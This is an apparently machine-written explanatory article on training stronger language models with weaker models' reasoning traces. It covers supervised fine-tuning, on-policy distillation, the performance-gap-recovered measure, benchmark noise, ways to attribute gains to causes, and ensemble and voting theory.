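# Training a stronger language model on weaker models' reasoning: whether it helps, and where the gains come from

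## How a weaker model's reasoning can be used to train a stronger one

Weak-to-strong training improves a language model with help from smaller or less accurate models. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a mathematics problem, they usually write out intermediate steps before stating an answer, and these steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A developer can train one model on another's traces. The model that supplies the traces, labels or scores is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student.

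The teacher is usually the better reasoner. In the standard recipe that *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes, a very large model such as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), writes the traces, and a student of perhaps 3, 7 or 32 billion parameters learns to reproduce them. It is less clear why a weaker teacher would help, since a student that learns to imitate a worse reasoner ought to become worse itself. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, warn that training a student to match a weak teacher may limit the student to the teacher's level.

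A stronger model can still improve by training on a weaker model's reasoning. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a student with 7 billion parameters on traces from a teacher with 1.5 billion, keeping only the traces that ended in the right answer. The student had solved 60.2% of a set of competition problems before training and solved 79.0% afterward, compared with the teacher's 59.0%.

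Developers have practical reasons to want a stronger model to learn from a weaker one's reasoning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* that the best existing model has no stronger teacher. Small models are also cheap to experiment on. A laboratory can work out how to train a skill in a small model and then transfer the result to a larger successor, or it can train several small specialists and merge what they have learned into one large model. Park and colleagues test both approaches.

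### Supervised fine-tuning

Most of these studies train the student by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example texts. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a question, with a target text $y$. At every position in the target, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token which really comes next gets a higher one. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

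$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's parameters, $D$ is the set of examples, $y_t$ is the token at position $t of the target, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the student most where it was unlikely to write the target token.

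The formula does not depend on whether the target is true. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough student, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match those of the process that wrote the targets, including its mistakes. Real training runs stop well short of that limit. Yuan and colleagues made five passes over a few thousand problems with at most one trace each, and their student already had considerable mathematical ability. Discarding the wrong traces also means that the student imitates text that is more accurate than the teacher's output as a whole.

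### Target, context or score

Weaker models can contribute their attempts at a problem, as in an example from *Weaker LLMs' Opinions Also Matter* (Chen, Pesaranghader and Sadhu, 2025). Six weaker models were asked how many animals a pet groomer handles each day if she spreads 8 dogs, 5 cats, 3 birds and 12 horses evenly over a week. Five reached the correct answer, 4. One of these added the animals to get 28 and divided by 7. The sixth model wrote down the same sum but got 38, divided by 7 to get 5.43, noted that the groomer cannot groom a fraction of an animal, and answered 5.

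The most direct way to use such a trace is to train the student to write it, with the question as $x$ and the weak model's text as $y$. Training on the correct trace makes "28" more probable after the sum. Training on the incorrect one makes "38" more probable, but it also reinforces many sound steps, such as counting up the kinds of animal, dividing by the number of days, checking that the result makes sense, and stating the answer last. A developer who knows that the answer is 4 can filter out the trace that ends in 5. This kind of filtering is based only on the final answer, so it would keep a trace that reached 4 through faulty reasoning. After training, the student answers new questions without the weak model.

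Weak traces can also serve as context. All six attempts, including the wrong one, go into the prompt with the question, and the student is trained to write the dataset's reference solution. Chen and colleagues call this method Mixture of Opinions. Unlike a student that imitates weak traces, theirs sees a correct worked solution to every training problem, even when the weak models all got it wrong. It also needs the weak models after training, because each new question must be accompanied by their attempts at it.

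The remaining possibility is to have the weak model score text that the student writes. No weak trace is necessary. Suppose the student has got as far as "8 + 5 + 3 + 12 =" and gives "28" a probability of 0.6, where the weak model, reading the same text, gives it 0.8. Training then moves the student towards 0.8, and it does the same for the other possible continuations and at every other position in the solution. This is on-policy distillation, "on-policy" meaning that the text comes from the student's own current behaviour. Its loss for one solution is

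$$\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the question plus everything the student has written so far, $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It reaches zero when student and teacher agree exactly, so a weak teacher used in this plain form is a ceiling once more. The recent methods are attempts to get round that. Yu and colleagues score with the difference between two weak models, one better than the other, added to the student's own starting probabilities. Park and colleagues let the weak teacher strengthen parts of the updates that an automatic answer checker already calls for, and never ask the student to match it.

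### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early test is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at OpenAI, and mathematics was not the point of it. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

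$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between a weak teacher's score and a strong student's ceiling that the student closes when trained on the teacher's labels. The ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision" found roughly that value on language classification tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. On predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the PGR was nearer 0.1. The paper attributes the gains to elicitation, meaning that the labels bring out an ability the large model already has and teach it nothing new. A student that imitated its teacher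 perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The students did copy some of their teachers' errors, though the larger ones copied fewer. The supervision consisted of bare labels or, in a chess task, single moves, so these results apply to reasoning traces only by analogy.

Later studies have applied PGR to newer models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97. The best AI-designed method scored 0.94 on mathematics but produced no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training. Yuan and colleagues adapted the formula to reasoning by using the same student's score after reinforcement learning, 80.2%, as the ceiling. Their headline recovery of 94% is (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2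 − 59.0). This formula leaves out the student's starting score, which can make a method look more effective than it is. On a 40-problem set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the teacher scored 27.5%, the untrained student 40.0% and the ceiling 57.5%, so the student would have "recovered" 42% of the gap before any training.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Accuracy in this literature is the share of test questions on which a model's final answer matches the known one, regardless of the reasoning steps that led to it. Papers often use the same three sets of questions.

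*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve. The problem about Melissa's animals is typical.

AQuA-RAT is a larger dataset of algebra questions, each with five options and a written rationale, so random guessing scores 20%. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) gathered about 34,000 questions of the kind that appear in the GMAT and GRE, the entrance tests for graduate schools, and paid crowd workers to write about 70,000 more in the same style. Chen and colleagues merged the test and validation portions and still had only 508 questions. At that size, one percentage point is about five questions, and the standard error of a score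 near 50% is about 2.2 points.

MATH is the hardest of the three. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 school competition problems (7,500 for training, 5,000 for testing) in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each answer is a number or expression that must match the reference exactly, allowing for equivalent notation. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of twenty problems, a computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Many later papers, including Yuan and colleagues', test on a 500-question subset called MATH-500.

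These benchmarks are now easy for the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to the maximum and their scores can no longer reliably separate them. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined meet that definition. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 do not report MATH-500. The students in weak-to-strong experiments are far smaller. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two that Chen and colleagues trained, solved 29.3% of MATH before training, which left plenty of room to measure a gain. These benchmarks cannot show whether a gain at that level would also occur in a frontier model.

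### What "weaker" means

A "weaker" model can be one that has fewer parameters than another, gets fewer answers right on the task, or has had less post-training, which is the training that follows the initial pass over a huge body of text. Papers often use the word for all three, but a model can easily be weaker in one sense and not in the others.

Even among ordinary open models, a smaller model is sometimes more accurate than a larger one. Chen and colleagues rank their models by accuracy and describe the advisers as weaker than the student or comparable to it. Yet Llama-3.2-3B, an adviser to Llama-3.1-8B, scored slightly higher than its student on MATH (30.4% against 29.3%). Gemma-2-9B, an adviser to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, scored more than five points higher than its student on MATH and almost three points higher on AQuA-RAT.

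Post-training makes far larger differences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. This can affect scores more than size does, so a teacher called weak because it is small may solve more problems than its larger student. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.8% on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning, while one with 32 billion parameters scored 60.4% without it. Yu and colleagues report a larger gap on four sets of harder competition problems, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 48.8% after reinforcement learning and an 8-billion-parameter one without that extra training averaged 17.0%.

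This makes the result at the start of this section less surprising. Yuan and colleagues define a weak reasoner as a teacher with "explicitly incentivized but limited reasoning abilities", so the post-training is part of the definition. Their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the 7-billion-parameter student. The teacher was also no less accurate overall, averaging 30.9% on the study's five benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for the student.

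In one of the cleaner experiments, Yu and colleagues scored the 8-billion-parameter student's text with two off-the-shelf Qwen3 models of 4 and 0.6 billion parameters, which averaged 14.9% and 1.7% on the competition problems. Both were smaller and less accurate than the student, and neither had the extra reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy rose from 17.0% to 23.0%. When the better of the two small models was replaced by the one that had been through reinforcement learning, the same student reached 51.8%.

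## How a gain can be divided among its possible causes

A student that improves after training on weaker models' reasoning may have learned something new from them. It has usually also trained on more text, learned a new format for its answers, and benefited from a developer's knowledge of which answers were right. To separate these causes, an experiment needs comparisons that each change only one of them.

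### Six candidate causes

Complementary knowledge is what the weaker model gets right and the stronger model gets wrong. If it explains the gain, the stronger model should improve mainly on the kinds of questions that the weaker model answered better. A suitable control trains the stronger model on an equal number of its own correct traces. The stronger model could already write those traces, so if they produce the same gain, the weaker model's knowledge was unnecessary.

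The gain may instead come from more distinct training text, whoever wrote it. If so, several attempts by one model should help about as much as one attempt each by several models, which can be tested by training on an equal number of traces from a single model. Repeated sampling can help. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which concerns reasoning about images as well as text, a student's average score rose from 50.5 with one training answer per question to 55.2 with eight. But extra text sometimes does little. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They scored 69.0% with 15,607 randomly chosen reasoning examples and 69.5% with the full pool, which was four times the size.

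Training can also raise accuracy by changing the format or length of the student's responses. A student may already be able to solve a problem but stop too early, or state its answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. In 35% of its mathematics answers, one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models omitted the final line that the prompt had asked for. The model scored 74.6% overall and 92.2% on the answers that included the line. If format is the main cause, a few dozen examples should produce most of the gain, and the choice of problems should matter little. Consistent with this, *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that models trained on 50 worked solutions did about equally well whether the solutions covered 50, 25 or 10 problems. To control for format, developers can rewrite the student's own traces to match the weaker model's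 in layout and length, then train on those. They can also use a scoring program that recognises an answer wherever it appears.

Developers give the student information about correct answers whenever they filter traces by their final answer or train on reference solutions. If this information causes the gain, unfiltered traces should help much less, and the student's own traces should also help if filtered the same way. For Chen and colleagues' Mixture of Opinions method, the natural control is ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference solutions without the opinions.

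A filter also shrinks the dataset, so a fair test compares it with removing the same number of examples at random. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied various filters, and trained on 31,600 of the answers that remained. Random removal gave an average score of 41.6, and removing answers that a GPT model judged bad gave 40.0. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is far stronger than the student, so there were probably few bad traces to remove, fewer than there would be with a weak teacher.

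Developers can also pass on the correct answer more directly, by showing it to the teacher. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares several ways of doing so. Students improved when the teacher saw the answer only for questions it had got wrong, and then either explained that answer or corrected its own reasoning. They got worse when the teacher saw and explained the answer to every question.

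Extra text and computation at answer time can explain a gain only if the method keeps using the weaker models after training. If they do explain it, the gain should disappear when the weaker models' opinions are removed from the prompt, and the stronger model should benefit from the same opinions even without the training. The baseline therefore needs an equal amount of extra text and computation, for example by answering each question several times and taking a vote.

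The last possible cause is regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Varied text can do this without containing any useful information. If regularisation explains the gain, the gain should be largest when a student makes many passes over few examples. Rewordings of a single trace should also work about as well as traces from different models, so training on rewordings can serve as the control. Random damage to the text is probably not enough to produce the effect. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), grammatical errors in the training text had a negligible effect on GPT-2's accuracy, though the task was classification, with no written reasoning.

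### Separating variety from quantity

Source diversity, the number of different models that produced the traces, is hard to study because adding a model normally adds traces too. A developer who goes from one weak model to six has six times as many traces to train on. Different models also write traces in different styles. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as concise and those from DeepSeek-R1 as more detailed.

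Even an experiment with a fixed number of examples can leave the cause of a gain unclear. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer telecommunications questions and compares data from one teacher with data from several. After reinforcement learning, the multi-teacher version scored 75.0 on each of two tests, and the single-teacher version scored 65.2 and 72.9. The paper attributes this gap "cleanly to teacher diversity", but the multi-teacher pipeline also matched its teachers to the subject of each question, while the single teacher was generic. The multi-teacher version was also behind before reinforcement learning, with scores of 68.0 and 42.0 against 72.0 and 59.0.

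A two-by-two design can separate variety from quantity. It crosses the number of traces per question (one or $k$) with the number of source models (one or $k$), and trains a fresh copy of the student on each of the four datasets. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| | One source model | $k$ source models |
|---|---|---|
| One trace per question | 60 | 62 |
| $k$ traces per question | 66 | 70 |

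Suppose there are 6,000 questions and six weak models. In the top left cell, one model answers every question once, which makes 6,000 traces. In the bottom left, the same model answers every question six times, which makes 36,000. In the bottom right, each of the six models answers every question once, which also makes 36,000.

The top right cell needs six sources but only one trace per question, so each model answers a different 1,000 questions. The developer should assign the questions at random, so that no model gets an easier share. Filtering out incorrect traces can make the models' shares of the dataset unequal, because a model will fail some of its assigned questions. If correct traces from other models replace the failed ones, the better models will each supply more than a sixth of the dataset.

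The one-source cells also depend on which model supplies the traces. When Guha and colleagues used a single teacher for their mathematics data, the student averaged 49.0 on mathematics benchmarks with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 64.8 with DeepSeek-R1 and 71.6 with QwQ-32B. A mixture of the three might well score higher than Phi-4-reasoning-plus alone but lower than QwQ-32B alone. It is therefore safer to build the one-source cells once for each of the $k$ models and report both the average and the best result.

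Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tried the bottom row of the table in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on twelve solutions per puzzle, either all from one teacher or one from each of twelve teachers, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions. The twelve-teacher version solved more held-out puzzles. In a related comparison with a 4-billion-parameter student and equal numbers of traces, the twelve-teacher version scored about 18 points higher than the one-teacher version on pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

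These results favour source diversity, with two reservations. First, most of the teachers were larger than the students, so this was not weak-to-strong training. Second, the one-teacher condition always used the same 8-billion-parameter model, while the full set of teachers included several models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better teachers.

Variety can also exist within a single model's output. Zhang and colleagues had one model write every candidate solution, then picked two training sets of equal size, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. After reinforcement learning, training on the varied set gave pass@8 scores 3.4 to 6.2 points higher, averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks. The gap would probably be smaller against a random selection, because the comparison set was chosen to be uniform. The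 result still means that the left-hand column of the table contains some variety of reasoning, and that the design measures only what additional models contribute.

### Sharing out the gain

In the invented table, the full method raises accuracy by 10 points, from 60 to 70. If the developer adds quantity first, accuracy rises from 60 to 66, and adding more sources then raises it to 70, so quantity accounts for 6 points and diversity for 4. If the developer adds diversity first, accuracy rises from 60 to 62 and then to 70, so diversity accounts for 2 points and quantity for 8.

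Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two causes interact. Separately they add 6 and 2 points, for a total of 8, but together they add 10. In an ablation study, which removes one component at a time from the finished method, diversity would account for 4 points. In a study that adds components to the baseline one at a time, it would account for 2.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. For $n$ causes, the share of cause $i$ is

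$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big]$$

where $R$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, $P_i^R$ is the set of causes that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy when the causes in $S$ are present. Here there are two orders, so diversity gets $(2+4)/2 = 3$ points and quantity gets $(8+6)/2 = 7$.

The shares always add up to the whole gain, and a cause that never changes the accuracy gets a share of zero. But no experiment in the table shows a 3-point effect of diversity. A developer should expect to gain 2 points by adding sources to the baseline, and to lose 4 by dropping the extra sources from the full method. Diversity's share is 3 because the 2 points of interaction are, by convention, split equally.

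The average can even hide that either cause would be enough alone. If quantity alone gave 70, diversity alone gave 70 and both together still gave 70, each would get a share of 5 points, although the developer could drop either one without lowering the score. The shares also depend on the list of causes and on $k$. Dividing a gain among $n$ causes requires training $2^n$ students, or 64 for the six candidates in this section, so it is more practical to publish the individual cells and use the Shapley value as a summary.

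### What an experiment can hold equal

A "matched" comparison may keep the questions the same, or the number of examples, tokens or training steps, the compute used to sample the traces, or the correctness of the traces. It can rarely match all of these at once.

Two training sets with the same number of examples can have very different numbers of tokens, because models write at different lengths. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), two large models solved the GSM8K training problems, and the developers kept the correct traces. Qwen3.5-397B supplied 7,186 traces averaging 1,689 tokens, and gpt-oss-120B supplied 7,268 averaging 633. With equal numbers of examples, a student trained on the Qwen traces is trained on about 2.7 times as much text. If a developer mixes equal numbers of both and sums the loss over tokens, the Qwen traces also get about 2.7 times the weight. To equalise the tokens, the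 developer would have to cut the Qwen set to about 2,700 traces, which would cover well under half of the questions.

A fixed dataset size also forces a choice between more traces per question and more questions. Guha and colleagues kept every dataset at 31,600 examples, so sixteen answers per question left room for only 1,975 different questions. For science data without duplicate questions, the student averaged 35.0 with one answer per question, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with sixteen. With standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, this is weak evidence for a benefit, but it suggests that extra answers can replace extra questions. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) goes further and concludes that variety in the reasoning traces matters more than variety in the questions.

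The two-by-two design avoids this conflict by using the same questions in all four cells, but the bottom row then has $k$ times as many examples as the top. With the same number of passes over the data, it also gets $k$ times as many training steps. The developer can match the steps by giving the top row extra passes, but the student then sees each trace $k$ times as often and may overfit. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes the traces from the recipe, which covers how often the student sees each example, how the loss is spread over the text, and how many updates the training makes. Running the top row both with and without the extra passes would show how much of the gain from quantity comes from the recipe.

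If one model is right more often than another, a comparison can't equalise both the number of correct traces and the number of attempts. A model that is right a quarter of the time needs four attempts, on average, to produce one correct trace, while a model that is right half the time needs two. With equal numbers of attempts, the weaker model supplies half as many correct traces, and they come disproportionately from easy questions. A developer could equalise coverage (the share of training questions with at least one correct trace) by using only the questions that every model solved, but this would discard the questions that only one model could solve, where complementary knowledge would be easiest to see. Equalising attempts also doesn't equalise computation, because a small model can make many more attempts than a large one with the same computation.

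### How much of a difference is noise

Most of the effects in question are a few percentage points, which is close to the random error of many tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set that could have been asked. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

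A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. On a 500-question test, the standard error is 2.0 points for a score of 70% and 2.1 points for a score of 66%. If the two scores come from separate samples of questions, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 2.9 points. The 4-point gap between the bottom two cells of the invented table would then have a 95% interval from about −2 to 10 points.

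But the two students answer the same questions, and a paired comparison makes use of this. It gives each question a value $d_i$ of 1 if only the first student is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they agree. The standard error of the average difference $\bar d$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose that, of the 500 questions, the first student solves 50 that the second misses, and the second solves 30 that the first misses. The difference is still 4 points, but its standard error falls to 1.8 points because questions that both solve or both miss no longer add noise. The interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points.

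Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions an experiment needs. In a worked example that assumes no randomness in the models' answers, it takes about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference. If each model gives one randomly sampled answer per question, Miller's assumptions elsewhere in the paper imply about 3,900 questions. Sampling several answers per question reduces the error from this randomness but cannot remove the error from the choice of questions.

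On very small tests, the random sampling of answers can affect scores more than anything else. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. The variation was largest on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

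Some published gains were not confirmed by this kind of check. The OpenRS models were reported to improve by 10 to 15% with reinforcement learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests and found no statistically significant improvement. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces were more reliable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.1% on MATH-500, and a version trained on the OpenThinker traces scored 88.3%. Those traces came from a larger model, so the result supports the training method in general but not the use of weaker teachers.

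All of these calculations take the trained student as given. Training again with a different seed produces a different student, because the seed changes the order of the examples and may change some of the starting parameters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times with identical data and settings, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured in single runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances of 12 to 18 over five seeds on three language-understanding tasks (standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points). *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that Llama-2, trained with wrong labels on 40% of its examples, lost no performance under one seed, lost 11% under another and collapsed under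 a third.

Other training procedures are much more stable. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), scores on a trivia test had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three runs of plain fine-tuning and 1.6 points across four runs of a more elaborate method. A developer therefore has to measure the variation for the particular student model and training recipe. When repeated training would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the variation from how much the score changes between the last few saved versions of a single run.

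The variation between runs largely determines whether the two-by-two design is affordable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per condition that would detect a difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability when the standard deviation is $\sigma$:

$$m \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting the 4-point gap in the invented table would take about 26 training runs in each of the two cells if the standard deviation were 4.4 points, but four in each if it were 1.6 points.

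## What theory predicts about learning from weaker and differing models

Supervised fine-tuning makes a student more like whatever wrote its training text. Suppose a weak teacher answers question $x$ with the trace $y$ with probability $T(y\mid x)$, and the student would write the same trace with probability $S(y\mid x)$. Averaged over all the traces the teacher might write, the loss on this question is

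$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\big[-\log S(y\mid x)\big] = H(T) + \mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ measures how varied the teacher's traces are, and training the student doesn't change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which means $S = T$. The student then has exactly the teacher's accuracy. Park and colleagues note that on-policy distillation has the same limit, although it swaps the two models inside the KL divergence.

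A student model that imitates its teacher can become better than the teacher only if it fits the teacher's text imperfectly, if the developer changes the training target, or if the student's earlier training leads it to answer new questions differently.

Adding teachers does not remove the limit. If several models each supply the same number of traces, the student's target is the average of their distributions. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model that exactly imitates such a pool of experts has an expected score equal to their average, so it cannot beat the best of them. A student that copied three models with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% would score 60%.

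### How filtering changes the target

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the teacher answers question $x$ correctly. If the developer keeps only traces that end in the right answer, the student's target becomes

$$T(y\mid x,\ \text{correct}) = \begin{cases} T(y\mid x)/a(x) & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the right answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the teacher solves a question a quarter of the time, filtering out its incorrect traces makes each correct one four times as probable. A student that perfectly imitated the filtered traces would answer the question correctly every time. Filtering thus uses information from the answer key to raise the limit on the student's accuracy from the teacher's accuracy to 100%, at least on training questions that the teacher can sometimes solve.

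However, nobody filters the student's answers to new questions, and the formula does not show how much of what the student learned from correct traces will carry over to those questions.

Filtering also changes the mix of questions. If a teacher attempts an easy question and a hard one ten times each, and solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, about nine traces remain for the easy question and one for the hard one. The hard question's share of the data therefore falls from a half to a tenth. Keeping one correct trace per question restores the balance, but questions the teacher never solves still drop out.

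With several teachers, filtering traces by their final answer favours whichever model is better at each question. Suppose model A solves 80% of geometry questions and 20% of algebra questions, and model B does the reverse. If both attempt every question, model A supplies 80% of the correct geometry traces and model B supplies 80% of the correct algebra traces. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this kind of gain skill selection, in which an imitator can accumulate knowledge from specialised experts if they mostly produce data within their own expertise. The filter can create this condition even when the models attempt questions outside their expertise.

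Sampling from different models can also improve coverage. If attempts are independent, one attempt each by models A and B solves 84% of the questions, while two attempts by model A solve 66%. Model A alone reaches 84% with five attempts instead of two. In this example, extra sampling from model A can replace model B, but it could not do so for questions that model A never solves.

### Averages and votes

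For numerical predictions, there is an exact formula for how much disagreement between models helps. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for a group of neural networks whose outputs are combined into a weighted average. Let $f$ be the true value, $V_i$ the prediction of model $i$, $w_i$ its weight (the weights are positive and sum to one) and $\bar V$ the weighted average. Each model's error can be split into two parts:

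$$V_i - f = (V_i - \bar V) + (\bar V - f)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the models produces a cross term, $2(\bar V - f)\sum_i w_i (V_i - \bar V)$. This is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$(\bar V - f)^2 = \sum_i w_i (V_i - f)^2 - \sum_i w_i (V_i - \bar V)^2$$

The squared error of several models' average prediction equals their average squared error minus their average disagreement, measured as squared distance from the average prediction. Suppose the true value is 10 and three models predict 7, 11 and 15. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average 11.67. Their average prediction is 11, and their squared distances from it are 16, 0 and 16, which average 10.67. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of predicting 11.

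If the models instead predict 13, 14 and 15, they agree closely but are all too high. The average squared error is 16.67 and the disagreement is only 0.67, so the mean prediction still has a squared error of 16.

The formula guarantees that the average prediction does at least as well as the models do on average, but not that it beats the best model. In the first example, the model that predicted 11 did as well as the average prediction. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, but as the second example shows, low disagreement is not evidence of low error.

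Making models disagree can also make each of them worse. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on overlapping subsets of 200 examples, withholding different examples from each to make the networks differ. Withholding 40 examples per network gave about the same error as withholding none. In their other experiments, withholding examples sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it.

When models' errors are correlated, averaging helps less. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, apply the standard variance formula to groups of teachers. For $k$ equally weighted models whose errors average zero, with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, it becomes

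$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

Combining five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Flouro and Chadwick name shared training data and similar architectures as possible causes of correlation.

Averaging makes little sense for most mathematics problems, because the average of a right answer and a wrong one is wrong. A majority vote is the usual alternative. If five models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

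$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.683$$

The vote is about eight points more accurate than a single model. Now suppose all five models give the same answer on a random half of the questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. On the other half, they remain independent. The vote is then right 64.1% of the time, and the gain falls to about four points.

Voting can even lower accuracy when models find the same questions hard. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 30% of the time on the harder half, for an average of 60%. The vote is right on 99.1% of the easier questions but only 16.3% of the harder ones, or 57.7% overall.

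That calculation requires three correct votes out of five, but two matching votes may be enough when many wrong answers are possible. If no two wrong answers matched, the vote would be right on at least 47% of the hard questions. The benefit of voting therefore depends on both how often models fail together and whether they give the same wrong answer when they do.

### From a vote to a trained student

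The ambiguity decomposition and the voting calculation are about combining answers. By themselves, they imply nothing about a student trained on those answers, because the student must produce a single answer to a new question without its teachers.

*Transcendence* connects voting to training through temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its output. At a low temperature, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. If it has learned to imitate a pool of experts, that is the answer most of them would give. A student that perfectly copied the five independent models above would score 60% with ordinary sampling and about 68% at a low temperature. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this "skill denoising", which, like voting, requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

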